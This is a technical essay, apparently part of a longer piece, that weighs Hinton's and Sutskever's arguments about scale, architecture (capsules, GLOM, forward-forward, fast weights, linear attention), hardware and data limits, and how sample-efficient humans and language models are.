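The published figure is lower. In *Who Said What*, which Hinton co-wrote, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 digits. With correct labels, it misread 1.01% of new digits. When they gave each label a 50% chance of being changed to a wrong digit, the error rate rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%.

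Random errors in the labels tend to cancel out because they are spread over many wrong answers. When half the labels are wrong, half of the images of a 4 are still labelled 4, while each of the nine other digits gets about 5.6%. The network minimizes its average loss by predicting these probabilities, so its best guess is 4. With 80% of the labels wrong, the correct label still leads by 20% to 8.9%. It loses its lead only when 90% of the labels are wrong.

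A network needs more data when many of its labels are wrong. A label that is right half the time carries about 22% as much information as a clean one, so the 50,000 labels, half of them wrong, were worth roughly 11,000 clean ones. For labels that are right only 20% of the time, Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 should be worth about 1,150 clean ones. In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results.

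Systematic labeling errors don't cancel out. If teachers label 60% of all 4s as 9s, the network minimizes its loss by classifying 4s as 9s, and more data of the same kind only reinforces the error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 20 noisy labels for every clean one and made one particular false label increasingly common. Accuracy stayed about the same until that false label was nearly as common as the true one.

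In another experiment, Rolnick and colleagues trained networks of different sizes with 100 random labels for every clean one. A network with no hidden layers recognised 40% of digits, and a four-layer convolutional network recognised 91%. They conclude that larger networks tend to tolerate noise better, though these two also differed in design.

Real teachers make both kinds of error. Guan and colleagues mainly studied doctors who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors grading the same image agreed 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. A network trained to predict the doctors' average opinion had an error of 23.83% when judged against a panel of three specialists. The error fell to 20.58% when the team trained a network to predict each doctor's grades separately and to learn how much weight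 each doctor deserved. Knowing which teacher gave each label therefore helps, because some teachers are more reliable than others.

Zhang and colleagues' chess networks learned in a way closer to how language models learn. The team trained them only on games by players below a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable move instead of drawing at random from its predictions. This works like a majority vote among the players, which removes blunders that only a few of them would make. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, if all players contribute equally to every position, a perfect imitator that draws at random can't beat the best of them.

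But the network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. Masters are rated well above 2000, so voting improved weak amateur play only to the level of average amateur play.

For *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained a model on the text. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real non-experts, however, often share misconceptions, and then the most common answer can be wrong. A model can still learn the right answer if people write mostly about subjects they know, because better-informed answers are then more common in the text.

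Abreu and colleagues also describe a way for a model to answer questions that none of the experts could. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, a model that has learned both facts in a reusable form can say where the founder was born. This requires the shared structure described in Hinton's compression argument and, unlike voting, can produce answers that nobody wrote down.

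Hinton has since become more cautious about imitation. In 2024 he thought self-play might not be necessary, because of the digit experiment. On StarTalk in February 2026 he said a program that imitates Go experts will never get much better than they are. He now puts more hope in models that make their own training data.

### A trillion connections against a hundred trillion

In his best-known argument, Hinton compares a chatbot with a brain. In May 2023, he said that a brain has 100 trillion connections and that the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). Yet he said GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. In a *60 Minutes* exchange quoted by Digital Scholarship, he inferred that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

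The inference assumes that a synapse (a connection between two brain cells) and a parameter are comparable. They may store similar amounts of information. In 2015 Tom Bartol and colleagues estimated from the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that each holds about 4.7 bits. A parameter typically takes up 16 bits during training, but developers can often round it to 4 bits afterwards with little harm to the network's performance.

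Synapses and parameters are less alike in what they do. As Hinton explained on StarTalk, the brain needs separate detectors for edges at thousands of positions, dozens of orientations and several sizes. A convolutional network needs only one copy of each detector for all positions, and a transformer applies the same parameters to every token. One parameter can therefore do the work of many synapses. The brain also uses many of its synapses to control a body, which a chatbot doesn't have. So the 100 to 1 ratio of synapses to parameters is a poor measure of how efficiently each system stores facts.

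The other problem is that the chatbot has had far more data to learn from. Chinchilla trained on about 14,000 times as many tokens as the words a child hears by age 13. If a model holds a thousand times as much knowledge as a person after training on ten thousand times as many words, it has learned less from each word. The extra data is enough to explain the extra knowledge, without a better learning algorithm.

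Hinton told AIhub that a person makes at most about 10 billion eye fixations in a lifetime. If each fixation counts as a training example, his numbers give the brain at least 10,000 synapses per example. By contrast, the language model Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 training tokens.

Evolution cannot have made up the difference by setting the synapses in advance. Sohl-Dickstein points out in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* that the human genome compresses to about 700 megabytes, or about one bit for every 18,000 synapses. Genes could still specify the general wiring and a very good learning rule. Either way, the brain seems to learn much more from each example than backpropagation does in a network that starts from scratch. Hinton replies that a trained network learns new tasks about as efficiently as people do.

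By 2026 Hinton was making a more careful comparison, saying on StarTalk that brains and language models are "solving slightly different problems". Backpropagation is very good at packing a huge amount of experience into relatively few connections. The brain has plenty of connections and little experience, so it needs to learn as much as it can from each experience. Hinton sees this as one reason to think the brain may not use backpropagation. Unlike his 2023 comparison, this one doesn't imply that backpropagation is the better algorithm overall, and the evidence for it is much stronger.

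The comparison with the brain gives no reason to expect that connections alone would be enough for a network to surpass people. When the comedian Chuck Nice, a StarTalk host, suggested that a network with 100 trillion connections would easily do so, Hinton replied that it was an open question whether the predictable gains from more size and data were now tapering off. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network of that size would need 2,000 trillion tokens, about 1,400 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

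### Sharing weights and sharing sentences

The last argument concerns copies. A developer can run thousands of identical copies of a digital network and give each one different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights, and then all of them apply the average of these changes. With K copies, a shared set of weights w, a step size s and slopes g₁ to g_K, the update is:

new w = w − s × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

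If the copies read equal amounts of data, the result is the same as if one network had read all of it and taken a single step. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if, whenever one of 10,000 people learned something, "everybody automatically knew it" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

This lets the copies train the network faster, which makes very large training runs possible. Chinchilla's training took 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A single chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would have needed about 47 years, while a thousand of them could finish in 17 days if they lost no efficiency by working together. However, averaging doesn't help the network learn more from each example.

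People can't average the strengths of their synapses, because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to use what Hinton calls distillation, in which one person says a sentence and the listener works out how to change their own connections so that they would have said the same thing. Brown quotes him in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* as calling trying to teach someone quantum mechanics this way "a long, painful process".

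Copies of a neural network can share information much faster by averaging their weights than people can by talking. A sentence of 20 words has about 26 tokens, so at Chinchilla's 2.8 bits per token it carries roughly 70 bits. Hinton puts the figure at about 100, according to Stellar Moments' summary of one of his lectures. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured speech in 17 languages and found that it averaged about 39 bits per second. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they average their weights. A link that carries 400 billion bits per second, about ten billion times the rate of speech, could send that in 2.5 seconds. Hinton usually claims a smaller advantage, and in the Bristol lecture he put it in the millions.

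But these figures measure traffic, most of which is redundant. The copies all start with the same weights, so the only new information in a copy's update comes from the data it has just read. If it read 4 million tokens, the update contains at most about 11 million bits of new information, however many weights the copy has. This is still about 150,000 times as much as a sentence contains, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need some 200 hours to read the same text. The advantage Hinton describes therefore remains, though it is much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

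Hinton's claim that all copies of a network know whatever one of them learns also has limits that he tends to leave out. Two networks that trained separately may do the same job with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights would then mix unrelated neurons. The claim is true of training, but generally not of chatbots in use, because developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it. If one copy of a chatbot works out something new in a conversation, the other copies don't learn it.

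### The change of mind in 2023

Hinton came to appreciate digital copies in his last years at Google, while looking for a way to run language models on analog hardware. This would use about 30 watts, like a brain, instead of something like a megawatt. Each piece of analog hardware is slightly different, and a network would learn to exploit the quirks of the piece it ran on. In CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he called such computation mortal, because everything the network has learned is lost when the hardware dies. He also said that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog machines.

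Hinton never got the analog project to work. In the spring of 2023, while thinking about what analog computing would give up, he realised that digital networks might be better than brains. He had assumed for fifty years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but that autumn he told MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel* that he no longer really believed this. He said digital intelligence was probably just a better form of intelligence, which could not have evolved because it uses so much energy. At the University of Toronto that year, he also pointed to the rapid progress of models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM.

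In May Hinton announced that he was leaving Google and said publicly that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. He now claimed that digital networks are better than brains at accumulating and sharing knowledge, for which the evidence is good, and that they are, or soon will be, more intelligent. The second claim doesn't follow from the first unless knowledge makes up most of intelligence. It also leaves open how much it matters that brains learn a lot from so little experience.

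The change may also help explain why he accepted Sutskever's advice a year later. Once he no longer expected progress to come from imitating the brain, he had less reason to think that building bigger networks avoided the real problem.

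## The design changes Hinton still thinks are missing

Between 2011 and 2022, while Sutskever was arguing for bigger networks, Hinton proposed a new kind of unit (capsules), a new way of representing objects (GLOM) and a new learning procedure (forward-forward). None of them displaced plainer networks trained with backpropagation. The change he has kept asking for is fast weights, which he was already publishing on in 1987. He asked for them in his 2024 conversation with Sana and again on stage in New York in May 2026. Between those two events, fast weights returned in some large language models, in a form he didn't design.

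### Capsules

A convolutional network's shared detectors let it cope with objects that shift sideways, but it has no built-in way to handle changes in rotation, size or viewpoint. It needs extra detectors or extra training pictures to cover these changes, and ten orientations and ten sizes alone make a hundred combinations.

Hinton's answer was the capsule, which *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes as a small group of neurons that represents one thing, such as a nose. A capsule's output is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length gives the probability that the nose is present, and its direction gives the nose's pose, which includes its position, size and orientation.

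Each capsule then multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the pose of every larger object it might belong to. A tilted nose implies a tilted face, and the relation between the two is the same from any viewpoint. If the nose and the mouth predict the same face, there is probably a face; otherwise they probably belong to different things.

The network works out these assignments separately for each picture, through routing by agreement. Suppose the nose could belong to a face or a teapot. At first, the nose sends half its output to each. The network then measures how well the nose's prediction matches each candidate's current pose, and adds the match to that candidate's score. If the matches are 0.9 for the face and 0.1 for the teapot, the face's share rises to 69%. A second round with the same matches raises it to 83%. Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds.

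This worked well on small images, even against larger convolutional networks. A capsule network misread 0.25% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test, while a convolutional network with four times as many parameters misread 0.39%. On pairs of digits that largely covered each other, the capsule network's error rate was 5.2% and the convolutional network's was 8.1%. A year later Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, cut the best error rate on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys from many angles, from 2.56% to 1.4%. Their network had 310,000 parameters. The convolutional network they built for comparison had 4.2 million, more than ten times as many, and an error rate of 5.2%.

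Capsule networks had trouble with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, seven capsule networks together got 10.6% wrong, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the backgrounds, because capsules try to account for everything in a picture and real backgrounds vary too much. But in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), Hinton said "This thing just has to be right" and called the fact that it didn't work a temporary annoyance.

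One explanation is hardware. In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), Google researchers Barham and Isard found that capsules ran reasonably efficiently on ordinary processors but not on GPUs and other accelerators, which nearly all AI research uses. Accelerators are hard to program, so their software libraries offer a limited set of hand-tuned operations, which doesn't include the ones capsules need. The best workaround was to build capsules from the available operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary. Better software could recover some of the lost efficiency. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), Princeton students Nair and Jiang made training 2.2 times faster with custom code.

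But capsules also go wrong in networks small enough for anyone to train. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 capsule designs and found no sign of the hierarchy of parts and wholes that capsules were meant to produce, a failure that a faster chip would not have fixed. In a typical five-layer network, a capsule in the middle layers could send its output to any of 16 capsules but used fewer than two, almost regardless of the picture. By the fourth layer only about six of the 16 capsules were still active, because the training signal had faded before it reached the others. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) reports the same pattern on four sets of images, with more capsules dying and accuracy falling as networks got deeper. The best capsule model that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find got 60% of ImageNet pictures right, roughly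 what Krizhevsky's network had managed in 2012. By 2022 the best networks of other kinds had reached about 90%.

Hinton came to blame the design too. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), he conceded that capsules had not scaled well to larger datasets and that, unlike really practical ideas, they didn't "just want to work". He thought their basic weakness was that each capsule represents one type of part, so the network must decide whether a headlight and an eye are the same kind of thing. If they share a capsule, the network can't tell a car from a face, but if they don't, it can't use what the two have in common.

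### GLOM and the forward-forward algorithm

GLOM was Hinton's replacement, though the same paper opens with the statement that it "does not describe a working system". GLOM gives every location in an image its own stack of vectors, one each for, say, the nostril, nose, face and person at that spot. At each step, every vector moves towards a weighted average of its previous value, predictions from the levels below and above, and similar vectors at the same level nearby. Locations on the same nose should end up with nearly identical nose vectors. This island of agreement represents the nose, so the network doesn't need to reserve neurons for it in advance. Five years later, Modi and Rawat (2026) write in *Modern GLOM* that a working implementation remains elusive. In their earlier attempt, the network's internal representations collapsed when they trained it on ordinary classification. They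 propose a fix but leave its measurements to a later paper.

The forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, replaces backpropagation. As *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains, the network makes two forward passes, one with real data and one with false data, such as an image with the wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights to raise a score called goodness on the real data and lower it on the false data. Because no error signal travels backwards, the method could suit hardware whose components' exact behaviour is unknown, such as the analog hardware Hinton was thinking about at Google. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) found that it matched backpropagation's accuracy on two sets of small images but took much more time and energy. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, were the first to get a version working on ImageNet. The right label was missing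 from its five best guesses 25% of the time, which is about the error rate of image recognition before Krizhevsky's network in 2012.

### Fast weights

Most networks change on two timescales. Their activity changes with every input, and their weights change slowly during training. Hinton told Sana that the brain has many more. If someone unexpectedly says "cucumber", and five minutes later you listen through headphones to very faint words in a lot of noise, you will be much better at recognising "cucumber" than you would have been. The brain can't have kept a set of neurons active all that time, because it doesn't have enough neurons to do that for everything it hears. So the memory must be in temporary changes to the synapses.

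Hinton, Jimmy Ba and colleagues published a simple version in 2016. Alongside its ordinary weights, the network has a second matrix, A, which changes at every time step t according to the current activity h:

A(t) = λA(t−1) + ηh(t)h(t)ᵀ

The first term makes memories decay, so with λ at 0.95, a memory loses half its strength in about 14 steps. The second term is an outer product, a table whose entry for neurons i and j is the activity of i times the activity of j, so it strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The constant η sets how much it strengthens them.

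To recall something, the network multiplies its current activity by A. Suppose "cucumber" activates the first two of four neurons, giving the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), and η is 0.5. Later a faint sound activates only the first neuron, at 0.2. Ignoring decay, multiplying by A gives (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), which reactivates the second neuron and makes the pattern more complete. In general, each past pattern comes back in proportion to how recent it is and how much it resembles the present one.

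Ba and colleagues tested this on short strings of letters and digits, such as c9k8j3f1. After reading a string, the network had to output the digit that had followed a given letter. With 20 neurons, the fast-weight network was wrong 1.8% of the time, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the period, was wrong 61% of the time. The LSTM's error fell to 1.9% with 50 neurons and to zero with 100. The fast-weight network's advantage disappeared as the LSTM grew, as Sutskever would have predicted, at least for an easy task.

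Hinton says large networks lack fast weights because fast weights prevent efficient use of the hardware. Developers process many texts at once with the same weights, so the chip can do the work as one large matrix multiplication. This is no longer possible if each text has its own fast weights. He told the MIT CBMM panel that Sutskever knew this problem well.

When 500 texts share a matrix, the chip fetches each weight from memory once and uses it 500 times. With fast weights, each text has its own matrix, so the chip does only one multiplication and one addition for each weight it fetches. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do almost 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit weight, so it would be idle more than 99% of the time. Storage is also a problem, because a 70-billion-parameter network that gave every connection a fast weight would need 35 trillion of them for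 500 texts.

### Fast weights return

The way around this came from work on attention. In a transformer, each earlier token i leaves behind a key kᵢ, which describes what it is relevant to, and a value vᵢ, the information itself. The current token has a query q, and attention adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. Each token has to look at all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention uses the plain product of key and query as the weight, without the usual exponential, and then the sum can be rearranged:

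Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

The bracket on the right is a fixed-size matrix to which each token adds one outer product. In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out that this is a kind of fast-weight system that Schmidhuber had described in 1991. If the key and the value are both the network's current activity, and the matrix decays, the update rule is also the one that Ba and Hinton used.

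They also identified its weakness, which is that it only ever adds. If a story says that the key is in the drawer and later that it is in the coat, the matrix returns a mixture of drawer and coat. Their remedy was the delta rule, an old learning rule that first looks up what the matrix already returns for a key and then writes only the difference. With the decay that Songlin Yang and colleagues added in 2024, the update is:

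S(t) = αS(t−1) + β(v − αS(t−1)k)kᵀ

Here α sets how much of the old matrix remains, and β sets how completely the new value replaces the old one. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the updated matrix returns exactly v for that key. Yang and colleagues also found a way to split a text into chunks and compute the updates within each chunk as matrix multiplications, the operation accelerators do best.

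Large open models soon adopted it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, and three of every four attention layers use the delta rule. Alibaba reported that it outperformed the company's older 32-billion-parameter model at less than a tenth of the training cost, and processed texts longer than 32,000 tokens ten times as fast. In February 2026 the company used the same mix of layers in Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters. These models also differ from their predecessors in several other ways, above all in using so few of their parameters at a time, so the fast weights account for only part of the improvement.

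Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, ran a cleaner test for Kimi Linear in October 2025. It trained 48-billion-parameter models with and without delta-rule layers on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The model with the layers scored 51.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, compared with 47.2% for the model without them. On a test of texts with 128,000 tokens, it scored 84.3 compared with 81.3. With a million tokens of context, it produced each new token up to 6.3 times as fast. In smaller runs, Moonshot estimated that ordinary attention needed about 1.16 times as much training compute to reach the same loss. The layers therefore mainly improve speed on long texts, with a small gain in learning.

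However, MiniMax, a third Chinese company, built a large model in January 2025 mostly from a simpler kind of linear attention, then went back to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers said the earlier design had looked as good on the usual benchmarks but was worse, at larger scale, at reasoning that combines several facts.

Has Hinton got what he asked for? Only partly, I think he would say, and the numbers bear that out.

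Qwen3-Next has about 19 million fast weights for each text it reads, compared with 80 billion ordinary ones, while Hinton's argument from the brain is about temporary changes to synapses in general. Keeping the fast matrices this small makes them practical to use. They also vanish when the text ends, so they don't amount to continual learning. Ordinary attention already handles the cucumber example, since a transformer can look back at every word still in its context.

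### How designs compare as they grow

Capsules and the early fast weights both beat their rivals at small sizes, but small tests don't reliably predict results at larger ones. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google trained ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one at one size was often not the best at another. The plain transformer wasn't always the best, but it improved most reliably as it grew.

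When Google researchers introduced a transformer for images in 2020, it did worse than convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better after training on 300 million. The convolutional network's built-in assumptions help a lot when data is scarce, and less when a network has enough pictures to learn them for itself. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks with about as much compute as the best image transformers, and they reached 90.4% on ImageNet, about the same as the transformers. For recognising images, at least, the choice between two very different designs made little difference once the data and compute were equal, which is good evidence for Hinton's view of 2024.

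In language the design has mattered more. Kaplan's team found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but stopped improving after about a hundred tokens, while transformers kept improving. An LSTM has to store everything it has read in a fixed number of neuron activities. Fast-weight layers have a much larger memory, but its size is also fixed, and this still limits large models. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. A model built on Mamba-2, a close relative of linear attention, matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse when it had to copy from its input, for example to look up a number in a phone book. A hybrid of Mamba-2 with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average.

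These comparisons depend on how much a design learns per operation multiplied by how many operations per second the hardware can do with that design. A design that learns twice as much per operation but runs at a quarter of the speed learns half as fast as the plain one.

### The hardware lottery

That standard is obviously flawed because it depends on the chips people happen to have. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better. Neural networks are her best example. For decades, their results depended partly on the computers used to run them. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained networks of that size on three machines with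 GPUs.

Barham and Isard describe how the problem sustains itself. Engineers tune their libraries for the operations that popular models use. Researchers who try other operations see poor performance and give up, so engineers have no reason to support those operations. The scaling comparisons can't settle the matter because they include only designs that ran well enough to train at scale.

Hinton's own ideas give the objection mixed support. Capsules had a hardware problem, but they also had worse problems. Fast weights support the objection better, since the idea was sound but lacked an efficient form for decades. Even so, researchers revived them by changing the mathematics to suit existing chips.

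Hinton still hopes for chips that store each weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a component. Passing current through the component would then do the multiplication where the weight is stored. He told Sana that fast weights will work out eventually, once such hardware exists. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that future hardware may use weights in place instead of fetching them from memory, in which case sharing weights between texts would save much less. But if the components vary from chip to chip, as in Hinton's analog project, developers could no longer make exact copies of a network, and those copies are his main reason for thinking digital networks may be better than brains.

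## Sutskever's objection: limited data and poor generalisation

About a month after Hinton said that Sutskever had been basically right about scale, Sutskever left OpenAI. He then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which is looking for a better way to train models. Sutskever had persuaded Hinton of the importance of scale, but in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he explained to Patel why he now thought the field was short of ideas.

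### The age of research

Sutskever divides recent AI research into two periods. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tried different ideas to see what worked. Then GPT-3 and the scaling laws gave them a recipe, and from 2020 to 2025 they mostly followed it, putting more computing and more data into larger networks. Companies loved this, he says, because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas a research project may produce nothing. But pretraining data is finite. Computing has also grown so much that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform everything, though he is sure it would make a difference.

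Sutskever thinks the more fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model that does very well on hard programming tests may still introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix one, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

To explain how both can be true, he compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. On this view, a high score is a poor guide to how the model will do at anything else. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100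 hours, Sutskever said that such people just have "it", which doesn't explain the difference.

Sutskever thinks people may simply have a better way of learning than neural networks do, though he says he can't discuss his ideas about what it is. His reason is that people learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He accepts that evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case scale would explain part of the gap between people and neural networks.

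Sutskever has a commercial interest in this conclusion. His company has raised $3 billion, and Patel told him that by public estimates OpenAI alone spends $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever replied that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that an idea works. Krizhevsky's network needed two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel pointed out that people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Researchers therefore still need a large computer to show that an idea keeps working at scale, even though a small one may be enough to find it.

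### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the supply of public, human-written text suitable for training at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's own summary of the work, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continue, the researchers expect developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. The estimate already allows for some repetition, so training on the same text again won't extend the supply much further.

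These numbers fit Sutskever's remark about a hundredfold increase. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, a hundred times the computing power requires ten times the text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Ten times that is 360 trillion, which is more than the central estimate of the whole supply.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. When compute grows fourfold each year, the amount of text needed doubles each year, so a supply ten times larger would last only about three years longer.

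The estimate leaves out video, which Hinton expects to help. He told Sana that a model needs less language if it can also see and handle objects, and that there is an awful lot of video on YouTube. Gwern Branwen's speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, however, argues that adding images and sound has never greatly changed how fast the loss falls with scale.

### Getting more from the same text

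Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on the same web text up to 16 times, and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss. On its second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300.

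Larger networks gained less from repetition when the amount of text stayed the same. Four passes over a billion tokens were worth about 3.4 billion fresh tokens for a model with 59 million parameters, but about 2.8 billion for a model with a billion parameters. Chai and Xiong's fitted curves also imply that a fixed amount of text limits the useful size of a network. With half a billion tokens, the loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and about five passes, and any further computing raises it.

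That limit depends on the training method, however. Kim and colleagues used only 200 million tokens but set no limit on computing. With standard settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then increased weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which discourages memorising. With this change, larger networks always did better, although the fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43.

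Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better still. Together, three networks with 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than the curve predicts for a single network of unlimited size, possibly because each learned different useful features of the text. Kim and colleagues estimate that combining all these methods would let a developer match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. They also trained one small network to imitate eight, keeping 83% of the gain, by using distillation, which Hinton and two colleagues at Google had developed for neural networks in 2015.

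If the need for text doubles every year, a fivefold saving offsets a little over two years of growth. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist with larger datasets, but they measured the fivefold figure at 200 million tokens, and Qwen3 was trained on 180,000 times as many. Their results fit Hinton's 2024 emphasis on data and computation better than Sutskever's old advice to make networks bigger, because the best use of extra computing was to train several networks.

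### Children and language models

These savings are tiny compared with the gap in data between a model and a child. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 40 to 140 million by age 20. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million words for a college-aged adult. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 28 trillion words, which is 80,000 times the highest of these totals and 700,000 times the lowest.

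Making the network larger can't close a gap of this size. With either set of constants for DeepMind's loss formula, a network of unlimited size would still need between a seventh and a fifth of Chinchilla's training text to match Chinchilla. The formula is unreliable at such sizes, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for a larger network to close the gap.

Children don't learn from words alone, though. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, lists three things that might account for the difference: concepts children have before they learn to talk, what they see and touch while people are talking, and people's responses to them. *Baby Scale* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more of this data, the models improved at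 an acceptable rate on grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they improved more slowly than models trained on synthetic text. This is what one would expect if children learn much of their grammar from the words they hear and much of the meaning from what happens around them.

Branwen doubts that the senses explain the gap, because sights and sounds are highly redundant, and people who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence. Children also don't seem to choose their experiences especially well, since a child may watch the same video hundreds of times. Branwen proposes instead that brains learn efficiently because they have so many connections relative to their experience. A network with trillions of parameters might do the same after brief training on a small, varied dataset with very strong regularisation (measures such as weight decay that discourage memorising).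 If that worked, size would matter even more than Hinton has claimed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a small step in this direction, the curve had almost flattened out by 1.4 billion parameters.

### People and trained models on new tasks

Hinton had already addressed sample efficiency in October 2023, at the MIT CBMM panel with Sutskever. He said people had been comparing how much an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network can learn from a little data, and that the difference is much smaller when the undergraduate is compared with a trained language model on a new task. In his view, people learn efficiently because they have a rich prior, meaning everything they expect before they see the first example, and a digital network can have one too.

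Sutskever's later argument from mathematics and programming doesn't fully answer Hinton's reply, because it concerns only priors that come from evolution, and an undergraduate also has years of education. But the reply doesn't explain how the student built such a good prior from a few hundred million words at most, when the model needed trillions.

At the panel, Sutskever raised the difficulty of telling whether a chatbot solved a hard mathematics problem by reasoning or had seen something similar in its enormous training set. The same difficulty arises with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and have to discover which decks pay off in the long run. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that five language models did significantly better at it than people. But psychologists have been writing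 about the task since 1994, so the models may have learned what to look for from their training data.

Unfamiliar video games are a better test, because players have to work out the rules as they go. Early results favoured Sutskever. *Language and Experience* (2025) tested people and programs on ten games, with ten lives to learn each one. The median person solved nine. Agents that relied on a language model alone completed at most one level of any game, and none in seven of them. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 games. All three averaged less than 10% of the human baseline and took 12 to 18 times as long.

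Later results are much closer to what Hinton predicted. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared how many steps players needed to win each level for the first time. Reasoning models were close to the human distribution, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was the closest. Agents that had to learn the games by adjusting their weights needed orders of magnitude more experience, which is the contrast Hinton drew between trained and untrained networks. *DiG-bench* (2026) has 70 games that are mainly about discovering the rules, and at least one person beat each of them on a first attempt. On matched levels, Gemini 3.1 Pro took about as many steps as people, although the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, beat only one game. These studies used different games, so they can't show exactly how fast the gap is closing.

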